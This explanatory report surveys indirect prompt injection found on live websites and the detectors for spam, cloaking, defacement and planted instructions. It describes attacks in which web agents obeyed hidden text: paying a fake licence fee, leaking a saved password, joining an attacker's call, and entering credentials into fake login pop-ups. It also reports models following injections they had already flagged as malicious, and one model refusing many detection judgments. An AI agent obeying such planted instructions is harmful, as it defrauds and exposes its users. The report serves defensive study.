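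In March 2026, Unit 42 described 12 cases from its own monitoring data and, separately, a scam advert for "military glasses". The advert's page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI advert reviewer to approve it. The page's author had used so many hiding methods that the code included labels to keep track of them. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on advert review working against a system in use.

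Some of the sites Unit 42 described were scam sites that belonged to the attackers. The others were ordinary sites whose owners seem to have written the instructions themselves, such as a spa that wanted only favourable reviews. Unit 42 did not report that any of the sites had been hacked. Its article also includes a visible request that AI agents not follow the examples it discusses, so a page with instructions for AI agents isn't necessarily malicious.

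In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the instructions were in plain view, far more than in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Part of the gap arises because Khodayari and colleagues counted instructions in headers, which Unit 42's categories don't include. But even among instructions still present in ordinary page elements, they found only about 8% visible, so the two samples evidently differ. A filter that looked only for hidden text would miss a much larger share of the instructions in Unit 42's sample.

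*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's report for the security company Forcepoint, describes instructions on ten live sites, including requests for an access key, a donation and a visit to a site's administration page. It is unclear who controlled the sites. Sewani calls whoever wrote the instructions attackers throughout, but the site owners probably wrote two of them, since one sends users to the site it appears on and another tells AI systems to credit a named writer and suggest hiring him. A file-deletion command in the visible text of another site may have come from an outsider, but the report doesn't establish who put it there.

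Sewani argues that shared wording across sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a joke or an anti-scraping trick from one another would produce the same pattern.

The fourth report, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, appeared in July 2026 and describes sites that attackers built themselves. One posed as documentation for a Python library and contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The attackers had filled it with search terms and linked to it from GitHub, where they had nine similar projects. Another site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to rank the fake site first.

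Some sites appear in more than one report, so adding up the reports' cases would count some twice. The page asking for $5,000 is in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, and the running-shoe page is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents. That is a fair summary of the trend, but so far most of the identifiable traps are on the attackers' own sites.

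### How page format affects obedience

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions they collected work. They chose 100 different ones, took a page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise it in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The formats were:

- **Plain text**, the words left after a program strips out the page's code.
- **HTML**, the code itself, including styling and comments.
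- **Raw response**, the code together with the server's headers.
- **Rendered snapshot**, a structured description of the page as a browser displays it.

Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. On plain text, small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed it most often, in 8% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

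The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because they include failed runs, which produced no summary and so don't show that the model resisted the hidden instructions. These formats are long, and many runs failed because the input exceeded the model's limit. The failure rate was 20.3% for HTML and 25.8% for raw responses, compared with 0.7% for plain text. However, excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, and snapshots had the same low rate with few failures (3.5%). The advantage over plain text is therefore probably real.

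Plain text is riskier than HTML because stripping the code removes the evidence that a sentence was hidden. In the HTML, a model can detect that the sentence has a font size of zero or sits in a block that the browser is told not to show. After extraction, nothing in the formatting distinguishes the sentence from the genuine text around it.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) shows how hidden instructions can reach a model, using a fake council page about rubbish collection. The page listed a subscription at £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants. The text extractor dropped two of them, one in a code comment and one in an image description. The other four, including one in white text on a white background, came through as ordinary text. Along with the £52 price, a model would have read a request, hidden from human visitors, to tell the user the service was free.

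Extraction therefore keeps some instructions from reaching the model but makes the rest harder to recognise. If some of the 100 instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' test were in headers or comments, those would have been missing from the plain text, and the obedience rate among the instructions that reached the model would be higher than 3.9%.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from obeying it. In six runs across the study, a model identified the planted instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the instruction in about a quarter of runs, more often than any other group.

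The models in this test wrote only single summaries and could not click, pay or send anything. Most of the instructions were blunt commands that site owners had aimed at crawlers, so the test provides little evidence about text written for a particular task. Its result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which a hidden order to recommend a product succeeded in only 0.3% of cases.

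### Attacks on agents that can act

Agents with tools have done much worse in some tests. In a sealed environment, Zscaler tested an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit, on the fake Python documentation. Four of the 26 models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The page also listed its payment options visibly, because the scammers were targeting human developers too. Some models may therefore have paid because of the visible text alone.

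No model accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine when Zscaler also supplied the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but no official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

Shapira and colleagues studied a situation closer to a compromised reputable site. They built a harmless travel website with a comment section, posted malicious comments as an outside attacker would, and asked four agents to do ordinary jobs such as summarising a page. One agent, Do Browser, worked inside the user's own browser. It joined the attacker's video call with the camera and microphone on because the attacker claimed in a comment this would help it write a better summary. It also uncovered a saved Facebook password and sent it to the attacker. Another agent, Browser Use, uploaded a file from the user's computer.

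The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the type. These rates may not apply to today's agents, because the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The user's wording also affected the results. OpenAI's Operator posted an embarrassing comment after its user asked it to handle a summary "end-to-end" while the user was away for coffee. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator post without asking first when the request left out "end-to-end".

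The travel site had no reputation to exploit, and its owners' only mistake was allowing comments. An attacker could use the same method on any respected site with a loosely moderated comment section.

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on copies of real web pages, with an added pop-up that presented logging in as necessary to continue. An automated process worded the pop-up to suit each page, without knowing the user's task or which model the agent used. Agents went to the false login page and entered the user's private information in 86% of cases on average across the models tested, and in 79% across different agent designs.

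In Guo and colleagues' study, the attacker controlled a copy of the page at the attacker's own address. Someone who had broken into the original site could add the same pop-up to the real page, at its usual address. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a reputable address would make agents more trusting.

The 3.9% and 86% figures are far apart because the tests were so different. Khodayari and colleagues used text they found on the web, much of it jokes and protests, and asked only for a summary. Guo and colleagues wrote text to fit each page and gave the agent a login form to fill in. The 3.9% figure is a better guide to what the scanned pages can do now, and the 86% figure to what a determined attacker could do. The chance that a given browsing session will go wrong also depends on how often an agent encounters such text, so neither figure measures it.

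Commercial products remain vulnerable. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser, and another planted false entries in an agent's memory.

An agent can also be harmed by following a genuine site's own guidance. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that documentation files on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many AI agents installed automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, apparently about the same research, identifies the files as llms.txt, which sites use to offer guidance to AI systems. If "unowned" means that the files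 pointed to unregistered names, an outsider could have claimed those names, much as a scammer claimed the CDC's forgotten cloud address, and supplied the code without changing the operator's instructions.

### Instructions on hacked reputable sites

Confirmed cases of hackers planting instructions for AI agents on reputable sites are very rare. None of the scans and company reports above documents one on a university or government site. Hackers have put many gambling adverts, fake articles and false telephone numbers on such sites, so they have the access they would need to plant instructions.

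One possible reason is that few attackers have tried this. A hidden gambling link or a false support number can already make money from human visitors. A hidden instruction makes money only if an agent reads it, obeys it and has permission to do something valuable. The blunt instructions now on the web fail most of the time, and Google's researchers suggest that attackers previously found the technique difficult and unreliable. Investigators who recovered malicious code from hacked sites, such as the backdoored WordPress plugins, described spam and redirects but no instructions to AI systems.

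A rough calculation supports this reading for crude instructions. Suppose that 1% of the 24.8 million hosts in Khodayari and colleagues' scan, or about 248,000, had been hacked. Even if all 285 hosts with instructions were among them, only one hacked host in 870 would contain instructions. The true share would probably be much smaller, because operators seem to have written most of the text.

Alternatively, the instructions may exist but the scans may have missed them. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself when it requests a page, so a cloaking program can easily send it a clean copy. A Common Crawl scan would have missed the spam from the backdoored WordPress plugins because only Google's crawler received it. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data would also miss an instruction shown only to AI agents. A short-lived page might also appear and disappear between monthly snapshots,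 and a task-aligned instruction might not contain any phrase that the scans looked for.

Cloaking makes it impossible to put an upper limit on the number of hidden cases, but it isn't evidence that there are many. Successful attacks should also leave traces outside the web page, such as unauthorised payments, although a victim might not connect a payment with something the agent had read. Present evidence suggests that attackers have so far made little use of crude instructions that any visitor's software can fetch. The scans provide almost no evidence about how often attackers use cloaked or carefully worded ones.

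*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. Google expects these attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable. A more informative survey would request each page on hosts known to be hacked as a search crawler, as a person and as an AI agent, then compare the responses.

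## Signs of compromise on a page and across its site

A sign of compromise is an observable feature that is more likely if an outsider planted the page than if the page is genuine. No sign is proof, because universities sometimes write about casinos and ordinary sites hide text in their menus. But these signs come from the page and other pages on the site, so they can expose a planted page even when the site has an excellent reputation.

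Signs of compromise fall into four kinds. The first is mismatch, which is content that does not suit the site. An instruction addressed to AI systems counts as a mismatch here, because most web pages are written for people. The second is mass production, which leaves many similar pages, often at odd addresses or uploaded within a short time. The third is concealment, which covers hidden text and cloaking. The fourth is visible alteration, which covers defacement and other changes to an existing page.

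An agent can check some of these signs on the page it already has, while others need more fetches or data that only a search engine or archive holds.

| Kind | Sign | What an agent needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Subject or language foreign to the site | The page and the site's home page |
| Mismatch | A set of pages whose vocabulary is absent from the rest of the host | Two searches limited to the host |
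| Mismatch | Instructions addressed to AI systems | The page |
| Mass production | A search phrase in the address, or an unlikely folder | The page's address |
| Mass production | Near-identical neighbouring pages | A few more fetches |
| Mass production | A new address pattern or a burst of uploads | A search engine's or archive's history of the site |
| Mass production | The same pattern on unrelated sites | A search engine's index |
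| Concealment | Text that styling hides | The page with its code and styling |
| Concealment | A search summary that does not match the page | The search result and the page |
| Concealment | Different content for different visitors | Several fetches, sometimes from different networks |
| Visible alteration | A defacer's message or logo | A screenshot |
| Visible alteration | A difference from an earlier version | An archived or cached copy |

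### Comparing a page's subject with its site

For their 2015 survey of university and government sites, Liao and colleagues built a detector that works almost entirely from search results. It has six steps:

1. Collect 20 keywords that describe a domain ending, using its Wikipedia article and a search of its sites. The keywords for .edu included "education" and "student".
2. Choose spam terms that are foreign to the ending. A program represented each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in Wikipedia, and measured how far each spam term was from the keywords. Terms with an average distance of at least 0.6 qualified. "Casino" was 0.72 from .edu.
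3. Search the ending for one of these terms and note which hosts appear in the top 100 results.
4. Search each of those hosts twice, once for the term and once without it. The search without the term returns a sample of the host's ordinary pages.
5. Take the top ten results from each search and count the words in their addresses and summaries, leaving out very common words such as "she" and "do".
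6. Calculate the cosine distance between the two sets of counts, and flag the host if it is above 0.9.

If V is the list of word counts from the search for the term and W is the list from the ordinary search, the distance is

distance = 1 − (V · W) / (‖V‖ × ‖W‖)

V · W is the product of the two counts for each word, summed over all words. ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in V, and ‖W‖ is the same for W. The distance is 0 if the two searches return the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they return no words in common.

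Suppose the only words are "slot", "course" and "student", and a university's ordinary results contain them 0, 3 and 4 times. Results from a search of the same host for "casino" contain them 12, 0 and 1 times. V · W is 12 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4, ‖V‖ is √145 (about 12.04) and ‖W‖ is √25, or 5. The distance is 1 − 4 / (12.04 × 5), or about 0.93, so the detector flags the host. If the university taught casino management, the counts for the casino search might be 0, 4 and 3. V · W would then be 24, and ‖V‖ and ‖W‖ would both be 5, so the distance would be only 0.04.

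The paper includes a real pair like this. On a student portal at Spring Arbor University, the results for "casino" were full of words such as "dealers" and "slot" that never appeared in the ordinary results, and the distance was 0.97. At the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the distance was 0.14, because the casino results were about courses and shared words such as "education" and "university" with the rest of the site.

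The detector relies on spam words being repeated across pages as well as being out of place on the site. Spammers plant many similar pages to raise the rank of the site they are advertising, so the same out-of-place words recur throughout the ten results. By contrast, a research article that mentions Viagra is usually a single page, and it contains words such as "study" that are common elsewhere on the site. A single planted PDF might likewise not change the word counts enough to trigger a flag.

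The detector also found new search terms by searching near the spam it had already caught. On one California government host, the gambling pages were in a folder called "play", and a search of that folder turned up adverts for payday loans and essays. After 20 rounds of these searches, the list had grown from 30 terms to 597.

### How accurate the subject comparison is

Liao and colleagues first tested the detector on 300 infected hosts and 300 clean ones. The clean hosts were hard to distinguish from the infected ones because they contained the same spam terms for legitimate reasons. The table compares that test with their survey of restricted domain endings and its extension to .com and other general endings. An asterisk marks a figure calculated here from the paper's counts.

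| Hosts tested | Coverage | False positive rate | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 labelled hosts | 92% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| About 100,000 under restricted endings | About 90% | About 0.2%* | 1.5% |
| 23,098 under general endings | About 96%* | About 4%* | 9% |

The 0.4% and the 1.5% measure different things. The false positive rate is the share of clean hosts that the detector flags. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the hosts are infected. Half of the labelled hosts were infected, but in the survey of restricted endings clean hosts outnumbered infected ones by about seven to one. Because the survey had more clean hosts to flag by mistake for each infected one, a larger share of its flags were wrong even though the false positive rate was no higher.

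The detector was less accurate on general endings. The researchers checked 200 flagged hosts, of which 18 were clean, and 200 unflagged hosts, of which four were infected. They report a false positive rate of 8.4%, but that would be correct only if flagged and unflagged hosts were equally common. Only about a third of the hosts were flagged, so the rate is about 4%, still some 20 times the rate for restricted endings.

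A .com ending doesn't indicate a site's subject, so the researchers used labels from a service that describes individual sites. The labels "recycling" and "water" helped expose payday-loan adverts on a bottled-water company's site. Such labels would not help with an online drug library hacked to advertise Xanax, because the advert matches the site's subject.

Liao and colleagues also considered how spammers might evade the detector. An intruder could block search engines from the planted pages, put the advert in an image or add words that suit the site. The researchers argue that each of these would make the advert harder to find through a search engine, which defeats its purpose. This argument is weaker for a planted claim such as a false appointments number on a hospital's site, because words that suit the site make the number easier for patients to find.

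The check is practical for an agent whose search tool can limit a search to one host, because the researchers needed an average of 2.3 queries to find each infected host.

### Pages made in bulk

Mass-produced pages have patterns in their web addresses. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues looked for these patterns in samples of over a hundred billion addresses that Bing's crawler had seen. They started from an August 2010 attack on about 5,000 sites, all running the same online-shop software. The attackers had uploaded a script that generated a page for each of about 8,000 popular search phrases. The pages were in the images folder, and each linked to 40 similar pages on the same server and five on other hacked sites.

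The deSEO detector first looks for a change in a site's behaviour. It takes an address that contains search keywords, removes the keywords and checks whether the site had any addresses with the same beginning in an earlier snapshot. If a shop's site has never had addresses beginning "images/news.php?page=", their sudden appearance is suspicious.

Next it groups suspicious sites whose addresses look alike, comparing features such as the file name, the folder and the character between keywords. One attacker's script tends to produce similar addresses on every site it infects.

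Finally, it downloads 100 pages from each group and counts the links on each page. The count varies among genuine pages, but pages made from one template often have almost identical counts. If at least 45% of the pages in a group have the same count, a person inspects the group.

In the September 2010 data, 1.48 million addresses contained popular search phrases, and about 367,000 of these had a new beginning. They formed 290 groups, of which 14 passed the link test, and nine of those were malicious. In the January 2011 data, 16 of 272 groups passed, and 11 of those were malicious. About a third of the groups that the automatic steps selected were not malicious, but a person had to check only 30 groups to find 957 hacked domains.

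John and colleagues turned the malicious groups into address patterns and compared them with the top 100 Google and Bing results for 120 search phrases. The patterns matched at least one result for 36% of the phrases, nearly all on Google. A manual check found no false matches, and neither Google Safe Browsing nor Internet Explorer blocked any of the addresses.

To reduce the amount of data, John and colleagues excluded the 10,000 most popular sites from deSEO, believing they were better managed. This is an important gap, because the rule would have excluded many of the prominent university and government sites on which Liao and colleagues later found spam. John and colleagues noted that the finished patterns could be applied to popular sites too.

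Attackers could evade deSEO by leaving keywords out of addresses, though this might lower their pages' search rank. They could also vary the addresses from site to site, which would defeat the grouping but not the comparison with each site's history. A file uploaded through a public form might evade that comparison too, because it lands in the same folder as genuine uploads.

An agent can notice an odd address and open a few neighbouring pages to check whether they share a template, but it needs a search engine's or archive's records to tell whether the pattern is new. Some signs are available only to the search engine. For example, 46% of the hacked servers sent queries to Bing in September 2010, probably to collect text for fake pages, compared with fewer than 5% of the 500 most popular sites.

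The site-search adverts that Zhang and colleagues studied are easier to recognise from a single page, because the advert appears as the title of a "no results" page. John and colleagues noticed that fake pages were usually unrelated to the site's home page and sometimes in a different language. An agent can check for both differences with one extra fetch, of the home page.

### Hidden text and cloaked pages

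A program can find hidden text by loading a page in a browser and comparing the words in its code with the words on the screen. In *Eyes of a Human, Eyes of a Program*, Corbetta, Invernizzi and colleagues (2014) used a related comparison on 149,700 pages. They looked for content that people could read but programs could not, which is the reverse of instructions hidden from visitors. They also looked for counterfeit "seal" images that might deceive a person.

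Hidden text is a weak sign of compromise on its own, because uncompromised pages often contain it, for example in closed menus, collapsed answers and labels for screen readers. It is a much stronger sign when it consists of a block of casino links or instructions to an AI system. An agent has to check for hidden text before extracting the page's text, because extraction usually discards the styling that hides it.

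*Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages*, a 2006 report on a talk by Baoning Wu of Lehigh University, explains that detecting cloaking requires one copy of a page as a browser receives it and another as a search crawler does. Wu was interested in semantic cloaking, in which the copies differ in meaning and not just in structure.

Many differences between copies of a page are harmless. A site may send a simpler layout to a phone, or a different advert on every visit. In slides for *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues contrast a layout that adapts to the screen, which is not cloaking, with a page that loads for some visitors but returns a "404" error to others. An exact comparison would flag much of the web, so a detector has to compare what the copies are about.

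For the same project, the researchers acquired ten cloaking programs from the black market. An agent can get round some cloaking by imitating different browsers and adding or removing the Referrer header, but it cannot easily appear to connect from Google's network. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) points out that existing detectors could not catch cloaking based on IP addresses, and proposes one that works from the user's side.

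The title and summary in a search result often show the agent part of the page as the crawler saw it. If the summary offers cheap pills and the fetched page is about marine biology, cloaking is a likely explanation. But the page may have changed since the crawler's last visit, or spammers may have altered the displayed title through links to the page.

This comparison would miss an instruction served only to AI agents, because both the crawler and ordinary visitors would get the clean page. To find it, the agent's software would have to fetch the page again as an ordinary browser and look for text missing from the second copy. Even if the two copies matched, the page could still be compromised, because some hacked sites redirect each visitor only once a day, and in the attack that led to deSEO the redirect started only when the visitor moved the mouse.

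### Detecting instructions written for AI agents

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors can recognise prompt injections on web pages. The researchers, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, built 38,675 pairs of pages, each pair identical except for an injection in one page. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live page that a browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

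That is far more real examples than the earlier scans found, but it does not show how many came from hacked reputable sites. The researchers replaced names and web addresses to protect privacy and did not sort the cases by who planted the text. In 24.4% of all pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page, most often English on a non-English page. An agent can check for that mismatch without fetching anything else.

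The researchers tested detectors on four versions of each page: its HTML code, Markdown (a simplified text format), a screenshot, and the accessibility tree (the structured description that browsers provide for screen readers). They also trained two small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. They trained these on pairs of attacked and clean versions of the same page to score the attacked version higher, so the detectors could not just learn which subjects or layouts were common among attacked pages.

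The table shows some of the results. Half of the test pages contained an injection, so the coverage figures can be calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

| Detector | Version of the page | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
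| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 80% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Accessibility tree | 90% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Accessibility tree | 90% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Screenshot | 25% | 6.7% |

General-purpose models either flagged many clean pages or missed more attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages. Counting each refusal as a flag raised its false positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%. BrowseSafe-Guard did better and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models.

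BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same process. The way the researchers collected the pages probably also inflated every detector's score. They included a live page only if a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases flagged it and at least four of six votes by three AI models then confirmed the injection. The test would therefore leave out any injection that those models classified as harmless.

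The benchmark does not test detecting hidden text either. The researchers required each injection to appear in all four versions, including the screenshot, and moved it on the page if it did not. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to people, so a screenshot detector would miss those however well it did on BrowseSafe++.

Checking more than one version of a page can catch more attacks. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best text version, but 87.7% in at least one of the three. Flagging a page whenever any version looks suspicious would also flag more clean pages. The drop in coverage in Markdown varied with the attack's wording, from only about 4 percentage points for blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions to 14 to 16 points for some subtler types, such as text that tries to change the agent's preferences.

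A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. When a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same injection in a separate detection test 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Running the detector before the agent reads the page would avoid relying on the agent to detect the attack during its task.

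Attackers can also revise their wording. In another test, which counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After an automated attacker rewrote each one, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five models. This attacker targeted agents, but the same trial and error could be used against a detector.

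### Defacement and other changes to a page

Defacement is the easiest alteration to see. In *Meerkat*, Borgolte, Kruegel and Vigna (2015) trained a neural network to recognise it from a screenshot. The system opens the page in a browser, takes the screenshot and examines it one small square at a time. It doesn't need an earlier version of the page or any information about the site.

The researchers used over 9 million confirmed defacements and 2.5 million pages from popular sites. The network learned to recognise defacers' logos, bright red or green text on black, mixed alphabets, and common misspellings such as "greats to" for "greets to". On average it caught 97.9% of defacements and wrongly flagged 1.0% of legitimate pages. When tested on defacers whose work was not in the training data, it caught the same share and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate pages.

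In the main test, 99.7% of Meerkat's alarms were correct. That figure depends on the test set, which had nearly four defacements for every legitimate page. If one page in 1,000 were defaced, the same detector would catch about 98 of the 100 defacements among 100,000 pages and wrongly flag about 1,000 legitimate pages, so only about one alarm in 11 would be correct.

Defacement styles also change. A version of Meerkat trained on data up to December 2013 was tested on the next five months. Its false positive rate rose from 1.4% in January to 2.8% in the later months, but monthly updates kept it at or below 1.4%. A defacer could try to evade Meerkat by recognising its browser and showing it the normal page, or by delaying the message until after the screenshot. Most spammers wouldn't need to do either, because hidden links and ordinary-looking adverts don't resemble defacements.

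*Delta* (Borgolte, Kruegel and Vigna, 2013) describes an earlier system from the same research group that compares two versions of a page. The system extracts the code that was added or removed and groups similar changes from different sites, with at least ten changes in each group. A separate malware detector then examines ten samples and decides whether the group is malicious.

Delta ran beside a web crawler for four months and compared 26.5 million pairs of page versions. It found 67,038 groups of changes, including harmless ones such as changes to Facebook's "like" button. One malicious group came from forums that all used the same Chinese software, Discuz!X. An attacker had added the same script to each forum to send visitors to a server that tried to infect their computers. Half of the comparisons took no more than 0.34 seconds, not counting the time to obtain the older version.

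That older version can come from the Internet Archive or a search engine's cache, so an agent could make a similar comparison for one page, but it would need a crawler's data to group changes across thousands of sites. An attacker might evade Delta by adding malicious code in several small steps, each harmless on its own. To counter this, the researchers suggest keeping the first version for comparison instead of replacing it after each visit.

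Comparing a page with an older version works only if an older version exists, and most SEO spam consists of new pages. A page's absence from an archive is a weak sign of compromise because archives also miss many genuine pages. Delta also relies on a malware detector, which can miss a false telephone number because the number contains no malicious code.

### A changed figure on a genuine page

Suppose an intruder edits a hospital's page about a medicine, changing the maximum daily dose from 40 mg to 400 mg. The subject suits the site, the address is years old, and there are no copies elsewhere. Nothing is hidden, every visitor sees the same page, and a screenshot looks normal. A prompt injection detector would find no instruction.

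Borgolte and colleagues call such changes "tiny defacements" and give the example of a defacer who alters a newspaper article because they dislike what it reports. They write that no defacement detector of the time could catch tiny defacements, and that these are either extremely scarce or rarely noticed. Either would explain why so few cases are known, so the small number is not good evidence that the changes are rare.

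An archived copy could show that the dose had changed, but not who changed it or why. Hospitals correct mistakes and update their advice, and a program that compared the two versions would flag a genuine correction from 400 mg to 40 mg just as readily. Delta would probably treat the edit as an isolated change, because it would not find nine others like it.

The agent might notice the error if it knows roughly what dose to expect. It could also check the dose given elsewhere on the site, such as in a patient leaflet, because an intruder who changed one page may have left the original figure on another. If the dose appears only once, the agent can't check it against the rest of the live site.

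## How to weigh a site's reputation against signs of compromise

An agent that reads a wrong dose on a hospital's page, with no sign of tampering, has little evidence to judge it by except the hospital's reputation. If the page advertises a casino, the agent also has an obvious sign of compromise. It could trust the domain, judge only the page, or combine the two kinds of evidence.

### Three positions

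The best argument for trusting the domain is that an attacker can control every word on a page but can't change the site's past. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) applies this argument to search engines that write their own answers. Anyone can publish on the web, so attackers can tune a page until it passes the search engine's content checks. Checks that look only at content will miss malicious pages and reject some good ones, so the paper concludes that search engines must also consider the publisher's authority. *AuthorityBench* (2026) treats authority as a property of the publisher, regardless of what any one document contains, and measures it mainly by applying PageRank to the links between whole domains.

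Checking a domain's reputation is quick and usually works. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that, on average, 86% of the sources Perplexity cited were credible and 0.7% were not. But if a credibility rating applies to the whole site, an injected page on a credible site counts as a credible source.

One argument for judging only the page is that the site earned its reputation through other people's work. The agent should check this page's text because that is what it will repeat or act on. Judging the page is also fairer to unknown sites. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* describes one such method, AuthGR, which scores a page from its text and a screenshot, considering layout, design and the density of adverts. It might well catch a crude casino page. But an intruder with an editor's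 stolen password can publish in the site's own layout, and someone can change one number in a dose without altering the page's appearance.

The third position is to start with an estimate, based on the site's reputation, of how likely a page is to contain an injection, and then revise it based on signs on the page. A good reputation lowers the initial estimate, but enough evidence of compromise can still outweigh it.

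### Combining reputation and signs with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 3 pages in 100 are injected, the odds that a page is injected are 3 to 97. Each sign then multiplies the odds by a ratio R:

new odds = starting odds × R₁ × R₂ × …

R = (share of injected pages with the sign) ÷ (share of genuine pages with the sign)

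A site's reputation and the page's topic set the starting odds that the page has been injected. A sign that is equally common on injected and genuine pages has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves those odds unchanged.

Liao and colleagues flagged 92% of the infected hosts and 0.4% of the clean ones in their test on labelled hosts, so a flag was 230 times as likely on an infected host as on a clean one (0.92 / 0.004). Nobody has measured these rates for single pages rather than whole hosts, so applying them to a page is only an illustration.

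A flag from the detector multiplies the odds that a page is injected by 230. Suppose an agent finds a page on a subject that spammers ignore, and puts the chance of injection at 1 in 10,000. A flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 230:9,999, a chance of about 2%. If the subject attracts a lot of spam and the starting chance is 3%, a flag raises the odds from 3:97 to 690:97, a chance of about 88%. Both pages could be on the same site, and the results would still differ because one subject attracts more spam.

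The absence of a flag is also evidence that a site is clean. The detector left 8% of the infected hosts and 99.6% of the clean ones unflagged, so not being flagged multiplies a site's odds of being compromised by about 0.08.

| Starting chance of injection | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 1 in 12,400 |
| 3% | 88% | 1 in 400 |

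The ratio of 230 is uncertain because the test included only 300 clean hosts, so a false positive rate of 0.4% means about one false alarm. If the true rate were 1.3%, a test of that size would still produce at most one false alarm about 9% of the time. The ratio would then be 69, and a flag would raise the 3% chance to 68% instead of 88%.

The ratio also depends on the detector's threshold. With a looser threshold, Liao and colleagues caught nearly all the infected hosts but wrongly flagged 4.4% of the clean ones. A flag then has a ratio of about 23 and raises the 3% chance only to 41%. The looser threshold makes a flag weaker evidence that a page is compromised, but it makes a pass stronger evidence that the page is clean, because almost no infected host passes.

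### Reputation depends on the subject

A university is the best authority on its own courses, fees and term dates, and its researchers' pages are good evidence about their research subjects. But the university has no special knowledge of an airline's telephone number, and a genuine university page that lists one may be an old note from the travel office.

A single score for a domain can't represent this difference. *AuthorityBench* takes its idea of authority from a 1983 work by Wilson, who described the extra trust people give to knowledgeable sources. A source can be knowledgeable about one subject and not another, but a domain's PageRank is the same for every subject.

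Models do adjust for subject to some extent. Besides the medical journal that models preferred for health papers but not for computer vision, Khan and colleagues found that models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The adjustment was weaker for news outlets, which cover almost everything. Models also sometimes got it wrong, for example by ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above the specialist conference WMT for papers on computational linguistics. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment with invented sources, most models slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the person or organisation in question. But these results don't show that a model would discount a university's reputation when the question is about an airline.

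Suppose a user asks for an airline's reservations number, and the agent finds one in a PDF on a university host, the kind of file that scammers planted in the support-number campaigns. The topic attracts scammers, so the agent starts by estimating a 3% chance that the file was injected. The file's vocabulary is unlike that of the rest of the host, which raises the estimate to 88%.

The user, though, wants to know whether the airline's number is right. Suppose a genuine university page has the current number 80% of the time and an injected page never does. Before the agent noticed the strange vocabulary, the chance that the number was right was 0.97 × 0.8, or 78%. Afterwards it is 0.12 × 0.8, or about 10%. Even 78% is low, mostly because a university is an unreliable source on airlines rather than because the page might be compromised.

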